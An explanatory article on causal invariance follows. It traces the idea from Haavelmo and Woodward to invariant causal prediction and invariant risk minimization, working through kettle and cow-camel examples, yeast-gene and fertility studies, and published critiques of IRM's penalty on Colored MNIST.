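# Causal invariance as a test of which features of a situation matter

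## What makes a feature of a situation substantive or spurious?

A relation between variables is causally invariant when it stays the same while other parts of the system change. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use causal invariance to separate the features of a situation that matter for an outcome from those that only tend to accompany it. The idea goes back to econometrics in the 1940s. Philosophers of science later built an account of causation on it, and since the mid-2010s statisticians have developed it into methods that learn from data gathered under several conditions. It can also be applied to anything that acts toward a goal, since only some changes in circumstances should change what such a system does.

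*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration, a thought experiment about an image classifier for cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A neural network can label nearly all of them correctly by calling green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel", but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. Changing the background from pasture to beach should not change the label, but replacing the cow with a camel should. The pooled photographs don't show this difference, because landscape and animal predict the label almost equally well.

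Real classifiers fail in this way. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, give the example of a commercial tagging service that recognized a cow in an Alpine pasture with 99% confidence, but left "cow" out of its top five labels for cows on a beach. To measure the problem on more than a handful of pictures, they trained a classifier on images from camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes, at ten locations in the American Southwest. It mislabeled 19.06% of test images from those ten locations and 41.04% of images from nine new ones, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the two error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, so the error still more than doubled at new locations. Scenery therefore can't explain the whole increase; the locations also differ in lighting and camera type. *WildIng* (2026)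 addresses the same problem with a model for geographical shift in wildlife images, tested on photographs from the African savanna and on the same Southwestern collection.

Anyone can see that the cow in the beach photograph matters and the sand doesn't. It is harder to give a general reason that would also apply when the answer isn't obvious, but causal models offer a possible one.

### A small causal model

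Suppose someone is making tea for guests and wants to know how many minutes the kettle will take. The minutes are the target, written Y: the variable one wants to predict or, for an agent, the outcome its goal is about. Let G be the number of guests, L the litres of water in the kettle and C the number of cups on the tray. A 3-kilowatt kettle needs about two minutes per litre, so:

- G ← whoever turns up
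- L ← 0.25 × G + noise
- C ← G + noise
- Y ← 2 × L + noise

Each line is a mechanism, a rule that determines a variable's value from its direct causes and noise. The direct causes are called the variable's causal parents, and the only parent of Y is L. The rules for all the variables, together with their noise, make up a structural causal model. The arrows point one way because adding water to the kettle lengthens the wait, while waiting longer does not add water.

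An intervention is an outside change that sets a variable or replaces its mechanism and leaves the other mechanisms intact. Putting twelve cups on the tray changes the third line to C ← 12 and has no effect on Y. Pouring in exactly one litre changes the second line to L ← 1, and the wait is then about two minutes however many guests there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* attributes this idea of interventions as replaced equations to the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

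An environment is a condition under which someone collects data or a system acts, and the model treats it as the result of one or more interventions. The tea-maker's home, a household that drinks from half-litre mugs, and an office where a cleaner keeps the tray stocked with a dozen cups are three environments. Each extra cup goes with an extra half minute of waiting at home, an extra minute in the mug household, and no extra wait in the office. The wait per litre is two minutes in all three. Invariance means that the relation between chosen features and the target stays the same across a stated set of environments, as the relation between litres and waiting time does here.

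*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) defines a set of features as invariant if the probability distribution of Y given those features is the same in every environment. The causal parents of Y are always invariant, provided that no environment acts directly on Y or changes its mechanism. Once the parents' values are fixed, Y depends only on its mechanism and noise, which are the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues use a slightly weaker condition, which lets the amount of noise vary between environments, within limits, as long as the average of Y given its parents stays the same. A kettle whose boiling times were more erratic in one environment but had the same average would fail Bühlmann's condition and meet theirs.

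A feature can be a cause of the outcome and still fail the invariance test. More guests lengthen the wait, but only by increasing the amount of water, and switching from cups to mugs changes how much each guest adds to the wait. The number of guests therefore fails the test, because the guarantee covers only direct causes. Invariance also doesn't ensure useful predictions. If the average wait happens to be the same everywhere, always guessing that average is invariant but not very useful, because it ignores every feature.

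### Inputs, mechanisms and everything else

Filling the kettle with a litre and a half of water instead of half a litre increases the wait from one minute to three. This changes only the input to the mechanism, so someone who knows the rule "two minutes per litre" can still predict the wait. Replacing the kettle with a 1.5-kilowatt model changes the mechanism, and the rule no longer holds because a litre now takes about four minutes. Taking the cups off the tray changes neither the input nor the mechanism, so the wait should stay the same, and so should any plan that depends on it.

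A substantive feature, on the proposal at issue, is one that is an input to the target's mechanism or whose change alters that mechanism. Water and wattage both qualify. A spurious feature is one whose correlation with the target shifts between environments while the target's mechanism stays fixed, as with the cups. (The color of the tray, which correlates with nothing, is merely irrelevant.)

One word conveniently covers both water and wattage, but changes in them call for different responses. The same rule gives a new output when the amount of water changes, but a new kettle needs a new rule. Someone who discarded the rule whenever the water level changed would never learn anything about kettles, while someone who kept it after buying a weaker kettle would get lukewarm water. Economists have made the second mistake. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*,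 recalls Robert Lucas's 1976 diagnosis that the macroeconomic models of the 1960s and 1970s predicted badly because their equations stopped holding when the policy regime changed. Pearl replies that a policy's side effects belong in the question put to the model, and that leaving them out is the user's error.

Machine-learning researchers often distinguish changes in P(X), the distribution of the inputs, from changes in P(Y|X), the distribution of the target given the inputs. This distinction is close to the causal one but does not match it. An observer who records only cups and minutes will see P(Y|C) change when the cleaner restocks the tray, just as it would if somebody had swapped the kettle. To tell that the mechanism has not changed after the restocking, the observer must also record the water.

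The line between input and mechanism also depends on the model. Let P be the kettle's power in kilowatts, and write Y ← 6 × L / P + noise. This gives two minutes per litre at 3 kilowatts and four at 1.5, so switching kettles, which changes the mechanism in a model without P, changes only an input in this one. A careless user who ran the test across both kettles without including power would see the minutes per litre shift and reject the amount of water, even though it is the only direct cause among the recorded features. Bühlmann's conditions exclude such cases by assumption, which is reasonable in a theorem but doesn't help someone who doesn't know whether the kettle has changed.

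Whether the animal's shape in the photographs is a cause of the target depends on what the target is. If the target is the label a human annotator would write, the shape is an input to the annotator's judgment and the sand is not. A new instruction to count bison as cows would change the mechanism that produces the label. One of the two fictional students in the dialogue that closes Arjovsky and colleagues' paper argues for treating the label as the target. If the target is the species itself, the shape is an effect of it, and predicting the species from the shape is an anticausal problem, meaning that a cause is predicted from its effects. A rule that admits only causal parents would then exclude the shape as well as the sand.

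### From Haavelmo's equations to Woodward's barometer

The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo had developed the core of this idea by 1944. Pearl recounts that in a 1943 paper, Haavelmo considered a government that uses spending and taxation to hold national income at a chosen level. Haavelmo changed the equation that determined income, left the equations for consumption and private investment unchanged, and worked out the policy's effect from the result. Later writers simplified the procedure by deleting the equation instead of changing it. On Pearl's account, this led to the do-operator, the notation that distinguishes setting a variable to a value from observing that it has that value.

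The procedure works only if the other equations still hold after the change. Haavelmo called this property autonomy and illustrated it with a car. Tests on a flat, dry road can establish a very accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the car's top speed. That relation is good enough for driving, but it has little autonomy because it holds only if everything else about the car and the road stays the same. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a great deal of autonomy because they describe how some parts work whatever happens to the others.

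Haavelmo considered a relation more autonomous the wider the range of structural changes under which it would continue to hold. He distinguished autonomy from a good track record, since a fragile relation can persist for years if nothing disrupts it. He did not expect a formal procedure to find the autonomous relations, because he thought finding them took factual knowledge of the subject and some intuition.

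The philosopher James Woodward based a theory of explanation on the same property. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) argues that a generalization explains something only if it would continue to hold under interventions on the variables it relates. Suppose that falling air pressure causes both storms and low barometer readings, so that the readings predict storms very well. If a random number generator picked the reading and the needle were nailed in place there, the correlation between readings and storms would disappear, which shows that the barometer reading does not cause storms.

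The randomness in this example matters because if the experimenter looked at the sky before setting the dial, readings and storms would stay correlated and the test would give the wrong answer. Woodward therefore requires that an intervention on X affect Y, if at all, only through X, and that it be uncorrelated with Y's other causes. These conditions are themselves causal, so the account can't reduce causation to something more basic. Woodward accepts this but denies that the circularity is vicious, because checking whether X causes Y requires causal knowledge about the intervention and Y's other causes, but not about the link between X and Y. That seems right as a defense of the definition. It also means that nobody can draw causal conclusions from invariance without making some causal assumptions.

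Like autonomy, Woodward's invariance comes in degrees and can hold within a limited domain. The rule that a kettle takes two minutes per litre to boil fails when the kettle is empty, but it still counts as invariant because it holds for any sensible amount of water.

### The proposal as an argument

The step from predicting to acting looks short. The tea-maker has a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions: read the water level, wait two minutes per litre, come back. Arjovsky and colleagues' dialogue suggests in passing that episodes of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, could serve as environments, so that the system would learn whatever part of its behavior leads to reward in all of them. Spelled out, the proposal is this:

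1. Behavior should track a feature only if the feature bears causally on the target.
2. Invariance across environments reveals which features do.
3. The environments, the variables and the target are not themselves arbitrary choices.

If all three hold, causal invariance is a principled test of which changes of context should change what a system does. Each can fail without the others, so each needs to be examined separately.

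The best support for the first premise is a worst-case argument. Bühlmann shows for linear models that the causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error when features can be disturbed arbitrarily strongly, without directly changing the target or its mechanism. A tea-maker who relies on the number of cups, allowing half a minute for each, will wait twenty minutes if there are forty cups on the tray. But other cases are worth planning for too, and in those a non-causal feature can be useful. A hiker who sees the barometer fall should pack a raincoat, although the barometer has no influence on the rain. The barometer will mislead the hiker only if someone has tampered with it.

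The direction of the inference matters for the second premise. Haavelmo knew that causes yield invariance. Bühlmann dates serious work on the converse, inferring causes from invariance, to 2016, when invariant causal prediction began testing sets of features for invariance. Invariant risk minimization extends the search to raw data such as pixels. *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo* credits Haavelmo with separating the definition of a causal quantity from its identification. A definition can be clear even when the data fail to single out one answer. For example, data from two environments that differ only in the weather outside will not show that the cups are spurious.

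The third premise gets the least attention in this literature, and the kettle example already raises doubts about it. Leaving power out of the model made an input count as a mechanism. If the data had come only from homes with quarter-litre cups, the cups would have looked as invariant as the water. For someone who wants enough cups for everyone, the tray is the first thing to look at.

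## How does invariant causal prediction find the causes of an outcome?

The second premise infers causes from invariance, and that inference is invalid as it stands. The direct causes of an outcome always pass an invariance test, but other sets of features may pass too. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, address this with a method called invariant causal prediction. It tests every set of candidate features and identifies as causes only the features that all the passing sets share. If the true set of causes is among the passing sets, any feature they all share must be a cause.

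### Testing every subset

The data consist of a target Y and some predictors X1, X2 and so on, and each observation carries a label for its environment. Peters and colleagues assume that for some subset S* of the predictors, one equation holds in every environment:

Y = μ + γ · X(S*) + ε

Here X(S*) stands for the predictors in S*. The constant μ, the coefficients γ and the distribution of the noise ε are the same in every environment, though invariant risk minimization later relaxed the requirement on the noise distribution. The noise must also be independent of the predictors in S*, but the predictors may be distributed quite differently from one environment to the next.

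Although this assumption is stated without reference to causes, the parents of Y (its direct causes) satisfy it as long as no environment intervenes on Y. Peters and colleagues prove this for linear structural causal models. Interventions may fix a predictor at a value, make it noisier or change how the predictors depend on each other, and the analyst doesn't need to know which variables they affect.

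The procedure has three steps:

1. Take a subset S of the predictors, beginning with the empty set, and regress Y on it. Reject S if the coefficients or the residuals (the gaps between predicted and actual values) differ between environments by more than chance allows at significance level α.
2. Do the same for every other subset.
3. Return the intersection of the subsets that survive. If none survives, return nothing.

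With unlimited data the tests would make no errors, and the third step would give what Peters and colleagues call the identifiable causal predictors for a set of environments ℰ:

S(ℰ) = ⋂ { S : S is invariant across ℰ }

Since S* is one of the sets in the intersection, S(ℰ) contains only members of S*. A new environment can remove sets from the intersection but never add any, so S(ℰ) either grows or stays the same.

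With limited data the tests do make errors, but a non-cause can enter the output Ŝ only if the test has wrongly rejected S*. A valid test does that with probability at most α, which gives the guarantee against false positives:

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

Testing a thousand subsets doesn't require the usual correction for the many chances of a fluke, because keeping a bad subset by mistake can only shrink the answer. The only harmful error is therefore rejecting S*.

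Peters and colleagues offer two versions of the test in step 1. The slower one fits the regression to all environments but one, predicts the outcome in the one left out, and checks whether the errors are too large. The faster one fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals across environments.

### A worked example

Let Y = X1 + noise and X2 = Y + noise, so X1 is the only cause of Y, and X2 is an effect of Y. All variables and noise terms have mean zero. In the first environment, X1 and both noise terms have variance 1. In the second, X1 has variance 4 and the rest is as in the first. In the third, the noise in X2 has variance 4 and the rest is as in the first. The table gives the slopes and residual variance from regressing Y on each subset of X1 and X2.

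| Predictors | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | variance 2 | variance 5 | variance 2 |
| X2 | slope 2/3, variance 2/3 | slope 5/6, variance 5/6 | slope 1/3, variance 4/3 |
| X1 | slope 1, variance 1 | slope 1, variance 1 | slope 1, variance 1 |
| X1 and X2 | slopes 1/2 and 1/2, variance 1/2 | slopes 1/2 and 1/2, variance 1/2 | slopes 4/5 and 1/5, variance 4/5 |

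With only the first two environments, the empty set fails because the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5, and {X2} fails because the slope of Y on X2 changes. {X1} passes, as it should. {X1, X2} also passes, although X2 is an effect of Y. Once X1 is known, X2 helps predict Y only by providing information about the noise in Y, and that information is equally good in both environments. The two sets that pass share only X1, so the method returns {X1}.

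With the third environment added, the relationship between {X1, X2} and the outcome is no longer the same in every environment, so the method rejects that set. It still returns {X1}, but it now estimates the effect more precisely. With only two environments, the coefficient of X1 could be 1 or 1/2, depending on which surviving set is the true one, and the confidence interval has to cover both values until the third environment rules out 1/2.

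If the second environment had been a copy of the first, every set in the table would have passed, including the empty set. Their intersection would therefore have been empty, and the method would have identified no causes.

How much the environments must differ depends on the model. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that the method can recover all the parents if a separate intervention shifts each predictor away from its usual average. But when one parent is a direct effect of all the others, a single intervention on that parent is almost always enough. Intervening on an effect of Y, as in the third environment, only shows that the effect isn't a cause.

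### Simulated data and yeast genes

Peters and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets in each of 100 settings, all of which met the method's assumptions. As guaranteed, the method selected a false cause in no more than about 5% of data sets, while the error rates of all the other methods reached 40% or more. It did less well at finding the complete set of causes, coming first in 23 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise.

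Peters and colleagues ran a harder test on data recording the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lack a different gene. With these data, a claim that gene A affects gene B can be checked by looking at B in the strain without A. They treated ordinary yeast as one environment and all the deletion strains as the other. They split the strains into three parts and judged each candidate cause using only the two parts that did not include its own deletion. They also left out any strain that lacked the target gene, since deleting it would be an intervention on Y. There were too many subsets of 6,170 genes to test them all, so for each target they used regression to pick ten promising predictors and tested subsets of up to three.

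At a significance level of 0.01, corrected for the number of deleted genes, the faster test produced eight cause-effect pairs that could be checked against the deletion strains. In six of them, deleting the supposed cause pushed the target's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its normal range. A random guess succeeds 9.2% of the time, and the chance of more than four successes in eight random guesses is below 0.1%. Two other causal methods each had two successes among their eight strongest pairs, and ranking pairs by correlation gave one or two.

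Six against two is a large difference, but eight pairs is a small sample and very few to find among 6,170 genes. The result also depends on the settings. When Peters and colleagues loosened a requirement that at least one subset fit the data reasonably well, the same test selected 21 pairs, of which nine were correct.

If all the assumptions had held, the chance of even one false discovery would have been at most 1%, so the two misses probably mean that either an assumption failed or the check was wrong. The check relies on one strain per deleted gene, so a single noisy measurement can make a real effect look like a miss. It also counts indirect effects as successes, so it is evidence that the method finds causes, but not that it finds direct causes. Bühlmann reports that a later analysis, which ranked pairs by how consistently they reappeared in subsamples of the data, got its top five predictions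 right and seven of its top nine.

### When the assumptions fail

Hidden common causes are the most familiar threat to the method. Suppose that on cold days the tap water is colder and the tea-maker also pours extra water, but nobody records the weather. A full kettle with few guests then suggests a cold day, and so a longer wait. If the environments differ only in how many guests turn up, litres alone will fail the test, because how strongly a full kettle suggests cold weather depends on the usual number of guests. The number of guests passes, both alone and together with litres, so the method returns the number of guests and misses the amount of water.

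That is a mistake, but guests are at least an indirect cause of the wait. Peters and colleagues show that any identifiable predictors are always direct or indirect causes of Y, even when there are hidden common causes. The proof requires a condition called faithfulness, which roughly means that separate influences don't cancel out exactly.

If an environment acts directly on Y, then under the same condition no subset of variables is invariant. With enough data, the method rejects every subset and returns nothing, which is unhelpful but not false. With too little data, some subsets pass the test anyway, and the guarantee doesn't apply to the variables they share.

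The same paper's study of 4,739 American high-school pupils may be an example. Peters and colleagues looked for causes of completing a bachelor's degree and split the pupils into those living less than ten miles from a four-year college and those living farther away. Of 8,192 possible subsets of features, 1,565 passed. Only two features had effects clearly different from zero in every subset that passed: the pupil's test score and having a father without a college degree. The analysis assumes that distance has no direct influence on getting a degree, which seems doubtful because a pupil who can live at home pays less to attend.

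The wrong choice of equation can do more damage than a hidden cause. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, construct a case in which the linear method names an effect as a cause:

- Y = X1 + ½X1² + noise
- X2 = ½X1² − X1 + Y + noise

The environments shift X1, and the two noises have equal variance. A straight line in X1 can't capture the square, so {X1} fails. But substituting the first equation into the second gives X2 = X1² plus both noises, so Y can be written as an exactly linear function of X1 and X2 plus noise. {X1, X2} is the only set that passes, and the method reports both as causes. This happens only when the functions are finely tuned. More typically, as Bühlmann notes, a linear test on clearly nonlinear data rejects every set.

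### Nonlinear relations and empty answers

Heinze-Deml and colleagues restate the test without an equation so that it can handle curved relations. A subset S passes if, once the values of S are known, the environment label carries no further information about Y. No useful test of such conditional independence keeps its error rate below α for every possible distribution, so the guarantee holds only if the relation is simple enough for the chosen test. Of the six tests they compared, one that fits a flexible model to the pooled data and then compares the residuals across environments performed well in most simulations. All six performed poorly when Y had more than two parents.

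Their main example is national fertility rates, with nine candidate causes. They use six continents as the environments, a choice they call debatable. Three subsets of the candidates passed the invariance test. One contained only the death rate of children under five, and the other two contained the infant death rate along with various economic measures. The three subsets share no variable, so the method returned no causes.

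But every passing subset included one of the two death rates, which are so strongly correlated that each can stand in for the other. Heinze-Deml and colleagues therefore report defining sets, the smallest groups of variables that share at least one member with every passing subset. The two death rates form such a group, so although the method identifies no individual variable as a cause, its guarantee still covers the claim that at least one of the two is a cause.

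They also used the models that passed to predict how fertility had changed between 1973 and 2008 on a continent left out of the analysis. Intervals designed to contain the true change 80% of the time contained it 88% of the time. Intervals from a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that used all nine variables, contained it 61% of the time.

For data that arrive over time, Bühlmann describes an extension by Pfister and colleagues (2018) that uses blocks of consecutive observations as the environments. More generally, the protection against false positives holds when analysts define environments using any variable that Y does not influence. A poor choice of environments only reduces the power to find causes.

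### Too many subsets

The number of subsets to search grows quickly, from 8,192 with thirteen predictors to more than a billion with thirty. The search can stop early if two passing subsets have no predictors in common, because the answer is then empty regardless of the remaining subsets. It is therefore fast mainly when it identifies no causes. With many predictors, researchers usually screen them first, using either boosting, as in the yeast study, or the Lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. If the screening keeps all the true causes with probability 1 − α, the overall guarantee weakens to 1 − 2α.

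A fast algorithm for the general case probably doesn't exist. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove that deciding whether any useful invariant subset exists is NP-hard, even with two environments, linear relations and perfect knowledge of all the correlations. NP-hard problems have no efficient general solution unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem remains hard even when the data single out one answer. But this is a worst-case result, and Gu and colleagues also offer a method that runs efficiently when the variables have a suitably simple structure.

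The original tests are also weaker than they need to be. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) gives an example in which the faster test never finds the cause, however much data is available. Y is X1 plus noise, and X2 is X1 plus separate noise. Between the first environment and the second, the variance of X1 rises from 1 to 4 while the variance of the extra noise in X2 falls from 4 to 1. The slope of Y on X2 is 0.2 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, so {X2} is not invariant. But with equal amounts of data from each environment, the pooled regression has a slope of 0.5, and its residuals have the same distribution in both. {X2} therefore passes the test, as does {X1}, and the intersection of the two sets is empty.

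Zhang and colleagues instead compare slopes and error variances fitted separately in each environment. For each predictor, their program searches for the subset of the other predictors that comes closest to being invariant. If even that subset is far from invariant, the predictor must be a cause. Each search can discard whole families of subsets without examining them, but their exact solver still slows down sharply as predictors are added. In their experiments, the procedure found more causes than the original method while still controlling false positives, although its guarantee holds only as samples grow large.

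Other successors pick the best invariant subset, usually the one that predicts most accurately, instead of taking the intersection. They return an answer more often, but they need a more informative set of environments. In the worked example with only the first two environments, the most accurate invariant subset is {X1, X2}, with a residual variance of 1/2 against 1 for {X1}, so such a method would count X2, an effect, among the causes. Adding the third environment prevents this error, although it made no difference to the original method's list of causes. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) instead assigns probabilities to the candidate subsets. Its exact version must also list every subset, while an approximate version does not and can handle many more variables.

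*Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations* (2026) applies the test to correlations between medical variables derived from language models' answers to comparison questions, not from measured data. It treats differently described patient populations as the environments and looks for subsets of predictors whose slopes are stable across them. A predictor that passes has a consistent association with the target in the model's answers. Whether that is evidence of causation in patients depends on how the model acquired its associations, which the test cannot determine.

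## Does invariant risk minimization find the features that matter in raw data?

Invariant causal prediction starts from a list of variables, such as genes, and searches over subsets of them. A photograph provides only pixels, and the same pixel can show a cow's flank in one picture and sand in the next. No subset of pixels has a stable relation to the label "cow", so a search over subsets would fail. It would also be too slow, because even an image of 14 by 14 pixels in two colors has 392 inputs and about 10^118 subsets.

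Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns features from raw data and requires them to be invariant. It can find the right feature in small constructed problems, but on ordinary photographs it has mostly done no better than standard training. Some of its failures come from the approximation that makes the method practical, but others would remain even if the original problem could be solved exactly.

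### From subsets to learned features

In an image, the causes and effects are the objects in front of the camera, and each pixel records a mixture of them. The same problem can arise with only two variables. In the worked example for invariant causal prediction, X1 caused Y and X2 was an effect of Y. Suppose the instruments record only the sum A = X1 + X2 and the difference B = X1 − X2. No subset of A and B is invariant across the three environments of that example, but (A + B)/2 equals X1, which is invariant. Finding the invariant feature therefore requires combining the inputs instead of selecting among them.

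IRM splits prediction into two steps. A representation Φ turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. (Arjovsky and colleagues use the word "classifier" even when the target is a number.) Let Rᵉ be the average error in environment e. IRM then solves this problem:

- choose Φ and w to minimize the sum of Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over the training environments,
- subject to the condition that, in every training environment, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower error than w.

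The second line expresses the invariance requirement. With squared error, the best classifier predicts the average of Y given the features. The same classifier can be best in every environment only if that average is the same in all of them, at least for feature values that occur in more than one. The first line discourages rules that are invariant but useless, such as always guessing the average.

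In the cow example, suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's. The best weight for a green background then differs between the countries, so a representation that includes the background violates the condition. IRM can use this difference only if the two sets of photographs have been kept apart. Machine-learning researchers routinely shuffle their data before training, which loses the information about where each example came from.

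### What invariance costs

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model much like the earlier one:

- X1 ← noise with variance σ²
- Y ← X1 + noise with variance σ²
- X2 ← Y + noise with variance 1

The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The table gives the best linear rule for each choice of features, with its mean squared error.

| Features | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
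| X1 | slope 1, error 10 | slope 1, error 20 |
| X2 | slope 0.952, error 0.95 | slope 0.976, error 0.98 |
| X1 and X2 | weights 0.091 and 0.909, error 0.91 | weights 0.048 and 0.952, error 0.95 |

Only the rule based on X1 keeps the same slope in both environments. Invariant causal prediction would reject even that rule and return nothing, because the leftover noise in Y doubles from one environment to the other. IRM accepts the rule because it imposes a weaker condition.

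In the second environment, the invariant rule has an error of 20, about 21 times that of the unstable rule, which uses both features. Anyone who compared the two on data from these environments, or from similar ones, would correctly choose the unstable rule.

The invariant rule predicts better than the rule fitted to both features only if the link between Y and X2 is badly disrupted. If the rule using both features is fitted at σ² = 20 and only the noise in X2 then changes, the variance of that noise must rise from 1 in training to more than 22 before the invariant rule does better. If someone instead sets X2 to a million, the rule using both features is off by nearly a million and the invariant rule is unaffected. The worst-case standard, which Arjovsky and colleagues also adopt, therefore rules out any weight on X2, but we can't tell from the training data whether the system will ever meet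 such an environment.

Other common approaches don't find the invariant rule in this example. Ordinary training, which researchers call empirical risk minimization, pools the environments and puts a weight of about 0.94 on X2. Minimizing the error in the worst training environment doesn't help, because it amounts to ordinary training with the environments reweighted, as Arjovsky and colleagues prove. A third approach looks for features with the same distribution everywhere, so it would discard X1, whose variance doubles.

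### The penalty used in practice

Solving the IRM problem exactly is very hard, since checking a single candidate representation means finding the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a simpler version, IRMv1:

minimize over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (derivative of Rᵉ(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

- Φ is now the whole predictor and outputs the prediction itself.
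- Rᵉ(Φ) is its average error in environment e. With this term alone, the formula is ordinary training.
- w is a dummy classifier, a single number that multiplies every prediction and stays fixed at 1.
- The derivative measures how quickly the error in environment e would change if all predictions were scaled slightly up or down. If it is zero, then for the usual error measures no rescaling would improve the predictions there.
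- λ sets how much a violation counts. At λ = 0 the method is ordinary training, and a very large λ leaves only predictors that no environment would rescale.

Fixing w at 1 loses nothing by itself, because Φ can absorb any multiplier. Arjovsky and colleagues also considered a more obvious penalty, the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment. This distance jumps at the desired representation, the one with no X2, because the best classifier scales even a trace of X2 back up to full size. A method that improves Φ in small steps therefore can't reach that representation.

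In the example with variances 10 and 20, ordinary training puts weights of 1/16 on X1 and 15/16 on X2. Scaling its predictions down by 1.5% would reduce the error in the first environment, and scaling them up by 0.8% would reduce it in the second. The penalty is therefore small but above zero, about 0.34 in each environment before multiplying by λ. The rule that predicts Y from X1 alone has a penalty of zero in both environments. The only other linear rule with zero penalty in both always predicts zero, and its errors are larger. IRMv1 therefore gives the right answer if λ is large enough. But λ must exceed about 41 before the invariant rule scores better than the ordinary one on IRMv1's objective, and the training data don't indicate that λ needs to be that large.

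Arjovsky and colleagues also tested IRMv1 on larger versions of this model, with ten causes and ten effects. In some versions they scrambled the inputs or added hidden common causes. IRMv1 estimated the weights more accurately than ordinary training or invariant causal prediction in all eight versions.

### Colored digits

Their best-known experiment uses images. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits in shades of gray, and Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a problem with a known spurious feature, Colored MNIST:

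1. Label each image 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip 25% of the labels at random.
3. Color each digit red or green to match its label, with exceptions. The color mismatches the label in 20% of images in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

Because of the flipped labels, the digit's shape predicts the label correctly at most 75% of the time. Color predicts it correctly 80% or 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. The color depends on the label, so it is an effect of the target, like X2.

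| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Ordinary training does far worse than chance in the test environment. IRM's accuracy comes within about six percentage points of that of a network trained without color, although no one specified color as the problem.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) report in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues did, however, use the test images to choose IRM's settings, including λ. Arjovsky's group trained networks with random settings and kept the one whose lowest accuracy across the three environments, including the test environment, was highest. They didn't tune ordinary training this way.

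The result depends heavily on how the settings are chosen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, repeated the experiment with a similar data set. When they chose settings by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, IRM scored 10.2% in the reversed environment and ordinary training scored 10.0%. When they chose settings using images from the reversed environment, the scores were 58.5% and 28.7%. Color also predicts the label in held-out training images, so choosing by accuracy there favors networks that rely on color. The original experiment shows that IRM can learn to ignore a spurious feature, but it may not be possible to get it to do so without data from the changed environment.

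### Failures of the penalty

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all the predictions would reduce the loss, and a rule that relies on color can pass this check. Kamath and colleagues show this in a simplified Colored MNIST with two inputs, digit and color. Both inputs and the target Y are either +1 or −1. The digit matches Y 90% of the time in every environment. Color matches Y 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, and 10% of the time in a reversed test environment. The table shows what three rules predict when the digit is +1. The loss is half the mean squared error.

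| Rule | Color +1 | Color −1 | Loss in reversed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with unlimited λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Exact IRM correctly ignores color, but IRMv1 at its strictest relies on color even more than ordinary training does. Yet its penalty is zero in every environment of this kind, including the two training environments and the reversed one.

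This happens because two errors cancel. In the reversed environment, digit and color agree in only 18% of cases. Y is then equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the best prediction is 0, and the rule's 0.96 is much too large. In the other 82% of cases, Y nearly always matches the digit, so the best prediction is 0.98 in the digit's direction, and the rule's 0.29 is much too small. Scaling the predictions up would help in the second group and do equal harm in the first.

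This rule does not satisfy exact IRM because exact IRM allows the classifier to be any function of the prediction, not just a multiplier. When the rule outputs 0.29, the average of Y is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other, so no single classifier is best in both. Kamath and colleagues show that IRMv1 learns the same rule no matter how many training environments are added, as long as color is wrong less than 28% of the time in each.

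The damage in this example is to the confidence of the predictions. The yes-or-no answers from all three rules still follow the digit, so they are right 90% of the time, even in the reversed environment. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on images with these proportions and chose among them using the training environments, IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss, close to the loss from always predicting zero.

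Sampling error causes a different problem. Real data never match the underlying proportions exactly, so a rule that is invariant in the population is not quite invariant in the sample. Kamath and colleagues imitated this by shifting the proportions in three environments by no more than half a percentage point. When they required a penalty of exactly zero, the only rule left was to predict zero every time. A user therefore needs a λ large enough to remove the spurious feature but small enough to tolerate noise, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

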